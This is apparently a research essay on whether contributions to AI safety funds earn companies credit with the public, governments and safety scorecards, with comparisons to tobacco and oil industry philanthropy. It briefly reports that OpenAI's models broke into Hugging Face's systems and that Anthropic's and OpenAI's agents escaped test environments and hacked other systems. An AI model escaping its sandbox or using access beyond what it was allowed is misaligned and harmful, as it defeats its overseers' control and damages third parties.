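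The protection also doesn't last. *Does engagement in corporate social responsibility provide strategic insurance-like effects?* studied share and bond prices and found that long-term CSR benefited firms, but that the benefit disappeared quickly after a second piece of bad news. Contributions to the AISF don't fit the long-term pattern well, because no company has announced a new one since 2023. AI developers can also expect more than one piece of bad news. A single payment is unlikely to have given OpenAI much protection by the time its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

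More worryingly, the insurance may encourage harm. In *Winning us with trifles*, Luo, Kaul and Seo (2018) studied American oil companies and found that donations softened the stock market's reaction to oil spills, but that companies that gave more went on to spill more. The link was stronger for spills the companies could control and in states where they faced weaker public scrutiny. According to Carlson School of Management's *Carlson Faculty Show The Dark Side of Corporate Philanthropy Reputation Insurance*, each $100,000 in donations was associated with spill damage of $160,000 to $1.9 million the following year.

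Luo and colleagues offer two explanations. Companies that expect to cause harm may give more in advance, or companies that feel protected may become careless. An AISF contribution alone seems unlikely to make a company careless, because so small a payment can't provide much protection. Nobody could run the same test on AI developers, because the FMF has only six members and only two contributions have a known value.

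### Investors, recruits and safety researchers

None of these experiments or share-price studies examined a safety fund. The experiments measured what students thought a few minutes after reading about a company, or what shoppers would buy and how much they would pay. An AI developer also cares about the opinions of people who know far more about it.

Share-price studies have reached different conclusions about how investors respond to corporate social responsibility (CSR). Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, examined environmental news about listed American companies from 1980 to 2009 and found that share prices rose on reports of responsible behaviour. *Corporate goodness and shareholder wealth* found a weakly negative reaction to good CSR news in general, but a favourable one when the company had a history of poor relations with the people it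 affected. Investors may therefore value CSR mostly as a way to repair such relations. Microsoft's and Alphabet's payments to the AISF were themselves too small to matter to shareholders.

People considering a job at an AI developer can ask its staff how much computing power the safety teams get and whether managers listen to them, so a modest gift to outsiders should have little effect on their opinion of the company. The gift could still matter indirectly if grants brought the company into contact with academics who later applied for jobs.

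Some safety researchers gave the companies credit for the AISF but still doubted their incentives. *The case for independent AI safety funding* acknowledges both the $10 million and the companies' own contributions to safety research. But it argues that AI companies have an incentive to prefer safety measures that help them financially, so researchers in universities and non-profits need a separate funder. The paper was written to make the case for such a funder, which was a reason to stress how it would differ from company funding.

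### Why polls would probably miss the effect

Polls on trust in AI companies in 2025 and 2026 are a weak test of whether the funds helped. If 5% of adults heard about the AISF and a fifth of them came to trust the companies because of it, trust would rise by one percentage point, but the margin of error for a change between two polls of 1,000 people is more than four points. Opinion also responds to new products, accidents and fears about jobs, so even a large rise in trust would not be evidence that the funds helped.

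Comparing companies would help a little. Amazon and Meta are not listed as AISF donors, so a pollster could check whether trust in the four donors has held up better since 2023 than trust in these two. But Meta's reputation depends heavily on its social networks and Amazon's on its shop, and people's views of those businesses could hide any effect of a safety fund.

A survey experiment would be a much better test. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a short news report that mentions a company's contribution or the same report without it, then ask both groups how much they trust the company. They would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Yoon and colleagues had about 25 per group, enough to reliably detect only very large effects. At $10 per person, the experiment would cost about $31,000, roughly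 half of a £50,000 grant from the Alignment Project.

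## How a contribution improves a company's standing with governments

Good standing with governments can be worth far more to an AI developer than public goodwill, because governments decide what a company must test and disclose, whether it may release a model, and who pays when a model causes harm. The simplest way a contribution can improve that standing is by leading a government to praise the company in public. Researchers who receive grants may also later advise officials and take positions that suit the donor. And lawmakers who see companies spending voluntarily on safety may feel less need for binding rules. Public praise is easy to document. Economists and political scientists have found the other two effects in other industries, but nobody appears to have measured them for a safety fund.

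### Praise from the UK government

When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, the UK government named both companies in the headline, subheading and first sentence of its press release. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said their support would be "invaluable", and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomed their "fresh backing". The only company representative it quoted was Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, who said that the hardest problems needed independent teams and that the gift complemented OpenAI's own alignment work. The release quoted none of the researchers who had just won grants.

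It gave only two sums, OpenAI's £5.6 million and the total of more than £27 million. It gave no figure for Microsoft, AWS, Anthropic or the government, so a reader can't tell how much of the total was public money. Lammy therefore applied the word "invaluable" to a contribution from Microsoft of undisclosed size.

The praise did not match the size of the contributions. AWS had contributed £5 million in cloud credits the summer before, nearly as much as OpenAI at face value, but the announcement mentioned it only once, fourth in a list of twelve other backers. The news that day was that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined. For a company that wants a minister's thanks, joining at a good moment helps more than making a larger contribution.

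The government had its own reasons to praise the donors. It presented the project as "cementing the UK's position as a world leader in frontier AI research". Narayan called trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption, which the government wants in order to raise productivity, shorten medical scans and create jobs. Famous donors help with these aims, and thanking them warmly may attract others. This is a normal way to run a fund, but it means the praise was not an independent judgement of how OpenAI and Microsoft behave.

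The praise may also not have led to anything more. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the UK government in February 2025 and OpenAI signed one that July, both before backing the Alignment Project. Google DeepMind signed one in December 2025, although Google is not a listed backer. These companies evidently didn't need to contribute to get a partnership.

A more serious worry is that AISI, which also tests the same companies' models for dangerous abilities, might hesitate to publish a harsh finding about a developer that helps fund its grants. But AISI already relies on the companies' goodwill for early access to unreleased models, and that access would be harder to replace than £5.6 million.

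### Influence through grant recipients

Companies' charitable grants can serve political ends. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and colleagues (2020) examined the foundations of large US corporations. When a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. When a member left Congress, giving to the district fell for a time. Donations from the company's political action committee, which gives money to election campaigns, followed the same pattern. Local needs alone would not easily explain this. Foundations also favoured charities with ties to politicians. A charity with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a grant, after allowing for its size and state.

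The researchers estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated. That amount was 2.5 times what companies gave through PACs and 35% of what they spent on federal lobbying. By the same estimate, nearly 94% of the giving had some other motive, so the study doesn't justify presuming that any particular grant is political.

*Hall of Mirrors* (2021), a later study by Bertrand and colleagues, looked at what non-profits did after receiving grants from corporate foundations. When a US federal agency drafts a rule, it invites public comments and discusses them when it issues the final version. The study matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with the foundations' grants and found that shortly after a company gave to a non-profit, the non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than those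 of other non-profits were. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's own comments.

All of this can happen without a non-profit changing its mind, because a company can fund groups that already agree with it so that they have the staff to write comments. Officials then hear what sounds like independent agreement, and may not know about the grant because such payments are hard to trace. The last pattern is the weakest evidence of influence, because a company may give to likely allies before rules it expects to go its way.

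Safety grantees are quite different from the charities in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*. A corporate foundation picks its own recipients and can direct money to a chosen politician's district, but a company that pays into a pooled fund gives up most of that control. The Alignment Project's first 60 projects, which AISI vetted, are spread over eight countries. AISF donors have more say in choosing grantees now that the FMF manages the fund, but they still share the decision with their competitors.

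*Hall of Mirrors* is a better comparison, because governments do ask AI safety researchers for advice. A researcher who hopes for another grant might be slow to support a rule that the donors oppose. But the cases differ in two important ways. Both funds publish the names of their grantees, so an official can look up the connection. And the donors disagree with each other about regulation, so there may be no common position for a grantee to echo.

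The non-profits that scrutinise AI companies most closely may also depend little on these funds. Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, advises the Alignment Project. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That grant is about as large as the Alignment Project's entire first round. An organisation with such backing can risk annoying a joint fund's donors. It still isn't fully independent of the industry, because Coefficient Giving's future budget depends partly on AI companies' stock market listings.

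Researchers could repeat the *Hall of Mirrors* analysis with safety grantees, but they would have little data. The AISF and the Alignment Project have made about 83 grants between them, and there have been few AI rules to comment on.

### Voluntary action in place of binding rules

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) sets out a standard economic model of how companies restrain themselves to avoid regulation. In the model, polluting companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes a lot of effort because many people have to inform themselves and organise. If they do campaign, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule.

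A simplified version shows how the companies can prevent the campaign. Let *B*(law) be the public's benefit from the rule it expects to win, *B*(voluntary) its benefit from what the companies already do, and *C* the cost of campaigning. A campaign is worthwhile only if

*B*(law) − *B*(voluntary) > *C*

If the law would be worth 100 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 30, voluntary measures worth 70 are enough to stop the campaign. If the campaign would cost 80, measures worth 20 are enough. Companies can therefore do less to prevent a campaign when their opponents find it harder to organise.

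Pre-emption need not leave the public worse off. In the first example, people end up with 70 whether they campaign or not, and the companies avoid a stricter rule and a political fight. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which voluntary action benefits both sides. They also found support for the model in US data from around 1990. Companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals faster in states with more members of environmental groups, which suggests that the threat of regulation caused real reductions.

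A safety fund fits this model badly, because a contribution doesn't restrain the company that makes it. OpenAI's gift pays for outside research but leaves OpenAI free to train and release whatever it likes. If lawmakers valued the gift correctly, it would stop a campaign only when the two sides of the inequality were already almost equal. A contribution could do more than that only if people overrated it.

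Experiments suggest that modest measures can have a large political effect. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) asked American voters, environmental activists and government officials how they would respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The response of activists and officials is notable because they follow the subject closely and should be harder to satisfy with a gesture.

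The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, and neither joint fund has full participation. Neither Meta nor Elon Musk's xAI is a listed contributor to either fund, and xAI is not a member of the FMF. The programmes in the experiments also limited what companies did, whereas the funds pay other people to do research. Both differences suggest that the funds would have a weaker effect than a pledge about conduct signed by the whole industry.

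### The charge against the Frontier Model Forum in 2023

When the companies founded the FMF in July 2023, sceptics told the Financial Times that the forum was a way to avoid stronger government rules, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'*. The linguist Emily Bender said regulation "needs to come externally" and argued that fear of machines taking over distracted people from data theft, surveillance and insecure work.

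Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, said the FMF might be the first true AI lobby. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Confino that companies know how their systems work, have money for research, and will always be ahead of regulators. He expected lawmakers to treat the FMF cautiously but make use of it. He thought policymakers, not the forum, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

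OpenAI, Google and Microsoft responded only by referring Confino to their press release, and Anthropic did not respond. Google argued publicly that the expertise of the forum's members would "benefit the entire AI ecosystem" through better tests and shared standards. The FMF's later statement that it does no lobbying is a more direct reply, although Fagan counts any attempt to influence policy as lobbying, which would include the forum's comments to US agencies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also invited "regulatory interventions" when he testified to Congress that May, but a company can invite regulation and still want to shape the rules, so his testimony doesn't settle the question.

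This criticism was about the association and came three months before the AISF existed. It is evidence that some people suspected the companies' motives, but not that anyone thought the fund itself would delay regulation.

The timing of US policy that autumn is evidence against a strong effect. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the companies' pledges as interim steps while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action". Five days after the companies announced the AISF, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Officials must have drafted most of it before the announcement, so the fund had little chance to change it. But neither the earlier pledges nor the FMF had persuaded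 the administration that voluntary action was enough. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The accord, the standards body and the King's principles

Any credit that companies earn with governments by contributing to the funds should be easiest to see in the agreements the two sides made in late 2026. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed one of these agreements. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while others call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to build internal controls, set up internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and have a committee of each board review the results, but none of these steps involves paying for outside research.

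The accord is a clear example of governments giving credit for voluntary action in general. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quoted Trump praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the safety teams and outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and the controls and committees a month later. It is unknown what happens to a company that misses these deadlines.

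In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path to a standard for self-regulation. Alex Pascal, who runs a Harvard research centre on technology and society, argued instead that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

It is doubtful that the accord pre-empted regulation, because the president already opposed regulation. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. The signatories also left room for legislation, writing that it might later make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". The accord's effect on Congress will be a better test, because members who prefer voluntary action can now cite it and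 those who want a law can use it as a first draft.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body. It could start by early 2027, according to a report by the news site The Information, relayed by Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting accidents, and certify outside auditors.

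FINRA, however, answers to a federal regulator, while the new body would have no government oversight. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, and went ahead alone after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. So although the new body looks like an attempt to pre-empt regulation, it seems to be at least as much a result of the government's reluctance as a cause of it.

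In the UK, companies took part in talks that produced the ten Dumfries House Principles. King Charles convened the first meeting in September, and the principles were announced at Buckingham Palace on 4 December (Ditchley Foundation, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). They include human accountability, safety, honesty and the fair sharing of benefits. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings, which do not include funding for research. There are no penalties for ignoring the principles. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed them but said that companies could not go on acting as if they alone decided what happens.

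The table sets out which companies had a claim to each kind of credit by early December 2026.

| Company | Listed contributor to either fund | FMF member | Signed the US accord | Planning the standards body | Named as taking part in the Dumfries House process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
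| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Companies could sign the accord without contributing to a fund, as Meta, Nvidia and xAI did. Nvidia and xAI had not joined the FMF either. Amazon and Microsoft had contributed but are not among the signatories, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting.

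The other two columns fit the idea that contributors are rewarded somewhat better. All three companies behind the standards body have paid into a fund, as have five of the six companies named in the Dumfries House process. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also develop the strongest public models, which would be enough to explain why they planned standards together and why the King invited them. The foundation also mentioned "other major technology companies" without naming them, so Meta or xAI may have taken part.

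The clearest case of companies citing a fund contribution to a government is still the AISF's 2023 launch statement, which referred to the White House pledge. The FMF's testimony to Congress is evidence of access, but the whole association had that access, including Amazon and Meta as much as the AISF's donors. Companies may well mention their grants in private meetings or long written submissions. But if officials gave those grants much weight, the terms of these agreements would probably reflect them in some way.

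### Investigations and bills

Contributing has not spared companies from regulatory scrutiny. Anthropic and OpenAI have each contributed to both funds, but in December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

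American politicians have been almost as hard on AI developers. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. None has become law, but Democrats, who are more willing to regulate, take control of Congress in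 January 2027.

These cases make it very unlikely that a contribution protects a company from regulation, but they are much weaker evidence against a small effect. Anthropic and OpenAI attracted the Commission's attention because their agents broke into other systems, and nobody knows whether the Commission would have acted sooner against a company with no record of supporting safety research. The bills would bind contributors and non-contributors alike, so they don't help us compare how governments treat the two.

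Even a small effect could repay a contribution. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI takes in $40 billion a year, so a maximum fine of 3% would be $1.2 billion, or 160 times its gift to the Alignment Project. If the gift lowered the chance of that fine by two-thirds of a percentage point, it would on average save the company more than it cost. Researchers could not detect a change that small with only a handful of companies and investigations to study.

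## How safety scorecards credit membership and outside funding

Safety scorecards grade AI companies on how responsibly they develop their systems. Their compilers publish what they counted, which makes credit easier to trace in a scorecard than in the opinions of the public or officials. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 yes-or-no tests to check whether companies had kept their promises to the US government. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports the letter grades that seven experts gave nine leading developers. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

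### The White House scorecard

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed up to eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and studying their risks to society. The wording was loose, so Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 narrower indicators and wrote a test for each. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it met the test, and nothing otherwise. Press reports, leaks and outside analyses didn't count, and neither did anything published after 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

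Each company's total is the percentage of the 30 points that it earned. OpenAI came first with 25 points (83.3%) and Apple last with 4 (13.3%). The six FMF members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Amazon and Meta, the lowest-scoring members at 66.7%, scored higher than IBM, which led the other ten at 53.3%.

### What FMF membership added

The study's appendix gives a reason for every score and mentions FMF membership in three places. One indicator is membership in a forum that develops shared safety standards. All 16 companies met it by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, so FMF membership made no difference on that indicator.

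Companies earn the other two points for sharing non-public safety information with other companies and for belonging to a restricted forum for sharing sensitive information about risks. Wang and colleagues accepted FMF membership as enough for both points, and all six members received them.

Each indicator is worth 1/30 of the total, or 3.3 percentage points, so membership added 6.7 points to each member's score. Without it, the members would have averaged 67.8%, still 27 points ahead of the other companies. Membership directly accounts for about a fifth of the full gap.

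The evidence behind these two points was thin. Wang and colleagues relied on the FMF's role as a forum for sharing information, and cited no specific exchange between its members. The members' formal agreement to share information dates from March 2025, after the study's cutoff. They may have shared information informally before then, but they got the points for belonging to the FMF. The researchers were stricter about sharing with governments, where only OpenAI and Anthropic earned a point. Both had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

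Contributions to the AISF did not affect these scores. Amazon and Meta aren't on the FMF's list of AISF donors, but they received the same two points as the founders. Members earned the points by paying their FMF dues. If the dues really are about $500,000 a year, a member paid roughly $75,000 for each percentage point, although it also received the other benefits of membership. IBM and Salesforce earned one of the two points by belonging to a different industry group, the AI Alliance.

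### No points for the AI Safety Fund

An AISF contribution would fit best under the indicator on advancing AI safety research. To meet it, a company must produce safety research or develop tools for testing models and making them safer. Twelve companies met it, including Apple with published papers, Nvidia with a free software toolkit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models, with a test of dangerous knowledge. All six FMF members qualified through their own work, so contributing to the AISF could not have raised their scores. The appendix does not mention the fund when explaining any company's score.

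Funding outside safety research might have been enough to earn the point for a company that did none of its own. Cohere, a Canadian developer, earned it partly through a programme that gives research grants. Inflection, a start-up, belonged to an industry working group on AI safety, but the researchers gave it no point because it showed no contribution of its own.

When the AISF launched, the companies linked it to their White House commitment to help outsiders find and report weaknesses. Wang and colleagues, who scored that commitment independently, did not count the fund. They used two indicators, both about bounties and prizes for people who report flaws, because the passages they scored mention bounties, contests and prizes but not research grants. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned both points and Google earned one, all for their bounty programmes.

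### Why $1 million counts the same as $1 billion

Suppose that a company with no safety research of its own earns the research point by paying outsiders. Its gift then adds

100 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 percentage points if it meets the test, and 0 if it doesn't.

Once a company has earned credit for contributing, giving more does not raise its score. A gift of $1 million and a gift of $1 billion each add 3.3 percentage points, so each percentage point costs the first company about $300,000 and the second about $300 million.

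Wang and colleagues also gave Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta one point each for advancing safety research, although the companies published different amounts of it. For 2023 and 2024, the Future of Life Institute counted 24 publications relevant to extreme risks from AI from Google DeepMind, 18 from Anthropic, 14 from OpenAI and five from Meta.

Where the study mentions sums of money, the researchers based the score on the money's purpose, not the amount. IBM earned a point for $30 million worth of technology and services to improve water management. OpenAI earned none for a $2 million fund for AI education that it launched with Microsoft, because the researchers thought the fund would teach people about AI's capabilities but not its nature, limits or effects.

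Wang and colleagues accept that yes-or-no indicators can leave out valuable information, but they chose them because narrow questions allow less personal judgement. That defence is reasonable, since two careful scorers still disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, and a ten-point scale would probably have produced more disagreement. The team also published its evidence, so others can use it to build a graded version.

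### Does membership explain the rest of the gap?

Membership might have helped companies beyond the two points. The FMF publishes technical reports that are partly meant to help companies meet voluntary commitments, and members could copy good practice from each other. But there are at least three other explanations for the remaining 27 points.

One possible explanation for the FMF members' higher scores is that they build the most capable models, which the commitments were mainly about. All six members signed in July 2023, in a first group of seven companies that averaged 69.0%. The eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The seventh company in the first group, Inflection, never joined the FMF and scored 36.7%, but one small start-up isn't enough to separate the effect of membership from that of being a leading developer. Wealth alone doesn't explain the scores. Apple and Nvidia,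 among the richest companies in the world, scored 13.3% and 50%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Selection could also explain the gap. The FMF admits companies that can already show support for safety research, so its members might have scored higher even without joining.

Finally, the study measured what companies published. A company with a large communications staff and long technical reports will do well, whatever it does in private. Two of Meta's 20 points are based on pages from 2022, before the FMF existed, about its work on climate change and AI education. Some points required no work. Anthropic received four points for labelling AI-generated sound and images because its models produce neither, twice as many as it received for FMF membership.

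The *AI Safety Index* shows a similar split with a different method. It doesn't include FMF membership among its 37 indicators, yet the four members it covers took the top four places. They averaged 2.07 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, while the five non-members averaged 0.64. So the members' lead doesn't come only from points for belonging to a forum. But the index can't show that membership caused the lead, because it compares the same leading developers with mostly weaker rivals.

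Amazon and Meta offer a better test because they joined the FMF in May 2024, ten months after they signed the commitments. Researchers could apply the 30 tests to what the two companies had published by April 2024. If both already scored about 60%, their final score without the two forum points, then membership added little to their scores beyond those points.

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations to governments that seek voluntary commitments. Each commitment should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. It should be written for a particular company or for companies with a particular role in the AI supply chain. The public should also be able to check it, for example through a report each company publishes six months after signing. The researchers want companies to clarify in these reports whether they did anything they would not have done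 anyway. Under these recommendations, a promise to "advance AI safety research" could become a promise to pay outside researchers a stated sum by a stated date, and the company would have to report whether the money was new.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute graded companies using expert judgement instead of fixed tests. It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. It then assigned each reviewer the domains that matched their expertise, so not every reviewer graded all six domains. Reviewers read the evidence on each company and gave the company a letter grade in each assigned domain, weighing the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get the company's overall grade.

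"Supporting External Safety Research" is one of four indicators in the existential safety domain, which covers how prepared companies are to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The other three are a company's strategy, its monitoring of AI systems used internally, and its own safety research. The table shows what the reviewers read about outside support and each company's grade for the whole domain.

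| Company | Funding for outside researchers | Other support | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid fellowships, amount not given; credits for using its models, usually $1,000 | Mentoring; deeper model access for a few testing partners | D+ |
| OpenAI | $7.5 million to the Alignment Project; credits of up to $1,000 | Mentoring; deeper model access for trusted assessors | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Research fund of $5–15 million a year | Mentoring; possible model access for grant recipients | D |
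| Meta | None found | Early model access for outside evaluators | F |
| xAI | None found | None found | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | None found | Models that anyone can download and study | F |

Reviewers of the index could see donation amounts and read about OpenAI's gift by name, but they did not read about the AISF, although Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all donated to it. The Alignment Project appears only under OpenAI, even though Anthropic had backed it since July 2025. One possible reason is that OpenAI announced a sum and Anthropic did not. The figure for Google DeepMind is less certain than OpenAI's because the institute's link for it leads to a third-party grants directory, not to Google.

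### How much a gift could move a grade

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the others in this domain only because of their research records and their support for external researchers. But no company scored higher than a D+, and the reviewers found that even these three had "no explicit safety strategy".

A D+ is worth 1.3 on the institute's scale. The domain makes up a sixth of the overall grade, so scoring 1.3 instead of zero adds about 0.22 to a company's overall score. That 0.22 reflects the company's own research as well as its support for other people's. If reviewers weighted the four indicators equally, outside support would make up 1/24 of the overall score, and improving it by a full letter grade would add only 0.04.

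Even so, a small improvement can matter near a grade boundary. OpenAI's overall score was 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute's table gives the company a C, although one passage in the text calls it a C+. With equal weights, OpenAI could have reached a C+ by scoring about half a letter grade higher on outside support. News reports repeat the overall letter grade but rarely explain its basis. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported OpenAI's C near the top and did not mention funding for outside research.

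Google DeepMind had the largest stated budget for outsiders but a lower domain grade than Anthropic, which had no large stated sum. This is only weak evidence that reviewers ignored the amounts, because the grade also reflects the three other indicators.

A different panel might have been more generous, since people who believe that the companies are risking a catastrophe are unlikely to be impressed by a grant programme. Axios noted that the Future of Life Institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of these reviewers, David Krueger, was a founding research director at AISI, which runs the Alignment Project. In comments published with the index, he called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

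### Which scorecard is easier to satisfy cheaply

The White House scorecard is easier to earn points on. Its tests are public, so a company can see in advance what earns a point and do just enough to get it. Joining the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) was enough for two points, and the researchers did not ask what a member had shared.

Expert reviewers can decide that signing a commitment is not enough. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had signed joint safety commitments but have no published safety frameworks of their own. The reviewers gave them only a little credit for signing, and one dismissed the commitments as "generic". All four companies got a D- or F for safety frameworks. They would have received full marks on a yes-or-no question about whether they had signed.

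Because the reviewers rely on judgement, nobody outside the panel can tell how much a particular gift affected a grade. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, and the reviewers' weights are unknown. OpenAI can't tell whether its $7.5 million raised its grade, and a critic can't show that it raised the grade too much. A company that already gives something has little reason to give more under either system, because it can earn no further points on the White House scorecard, and the reward in the *AI Safety Index* is small and impossible to predict.

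## What joint research funds did for tobacco, car and chemical companies

Cigarette, car and chemical companies responded jointly to public fears about their products decades before AI developers did. The cigarette makers' research council helped them deny that smoking causes disease. The car makers co-funded an institute whose findings supported stricter air pollution rules. The chemical companies' programme won international recognition, although its members cut pollution no faster than other companies.

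### The Council for Tobacco Research

By the end of 1953, several studies had linked smoking with lung cancer. The public relations adviser John Hill convinced the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies to support science rather than shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In January 1954, seven cigarette makers and seven other tobacco businesses formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they renamed the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) ten years later.

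The tobacco companies announced their joint research fund in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million people. The companies said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and to cooperate closely with public health officials.

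Tobacco companies paid for a lot of research through the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR). CTR spent about $317 million on research and made 1,335 grants. Its roughly 1,200 grantees worked at some 300 institutions and produced at least 6,400 publications, many in leading journals such as *Science*. These figures come from CTR's last scientific director, who testified for the companies in a federal lawsuit (McAllister, 2005, *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*). CTR's first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a famous cancer researcher who had run the organisation that became the American Cancer Society.

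Yet CTR paid researchers only about $20 million in 1997, while American cigarette makers spent about $5.66 billion on advertising and promotion.

$20 million ÷ $5.66 billion ≈ 0.35%

In 1998, cigarette companies spent $6.73 billion on advertising and promotion. At that rate, 17 days of spending would have covered all the research the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) funded in 45 years, ignoring inflation. But CTR's payments for 1997 alone were about twice the whole AI Safety Fund. Cigarette makers gave far more to their fund than AI developers have given to theirs, so a large contribution is poor evidence of good faith.

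Most of CTR's research had little to do with whether smoking made people ill. In a 1960 court case, Little testified that CTR had paid for no studies of tobacco smoke, which he considered a waste of time because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. CTR also sponsored no epidemiology, the study of disease patterns in populations, which had produced much of the evidence against cigarettes. In a 1989 survey of CTR's grantees, only one in six said their work had anything to do with the link between smoking and health.

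There were exceptions. CTR later spent about $12 million on contracts with one laboratory, and the work included large smoke-inhalation experiments on animals. McAllister's testimony also has a section on CTR-funded publications that linked smoking with disease or addiction.

CTR could help the tobacco companies without funding dishonest scientists. Most of its grantees believed that smoking caused serious and often fatal diseases, yet the companies could cite their support for these scientists while rejecting that view. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can shape a field in this way, by choosing which honest researchers to fund.

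### How the tobacco companies used their council

Tobacco companies publicised how much they spent on research because it was good public relations, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. In 1985 R.J. Reynolds ran newspaper advertisements that cited its funding of independent research and argued that the controversy over smoking "remains an open one". In 1990 the company told an elementary school principal that the industry had set up the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) in a "sincere attempt" to find out whether smoking was harmful.

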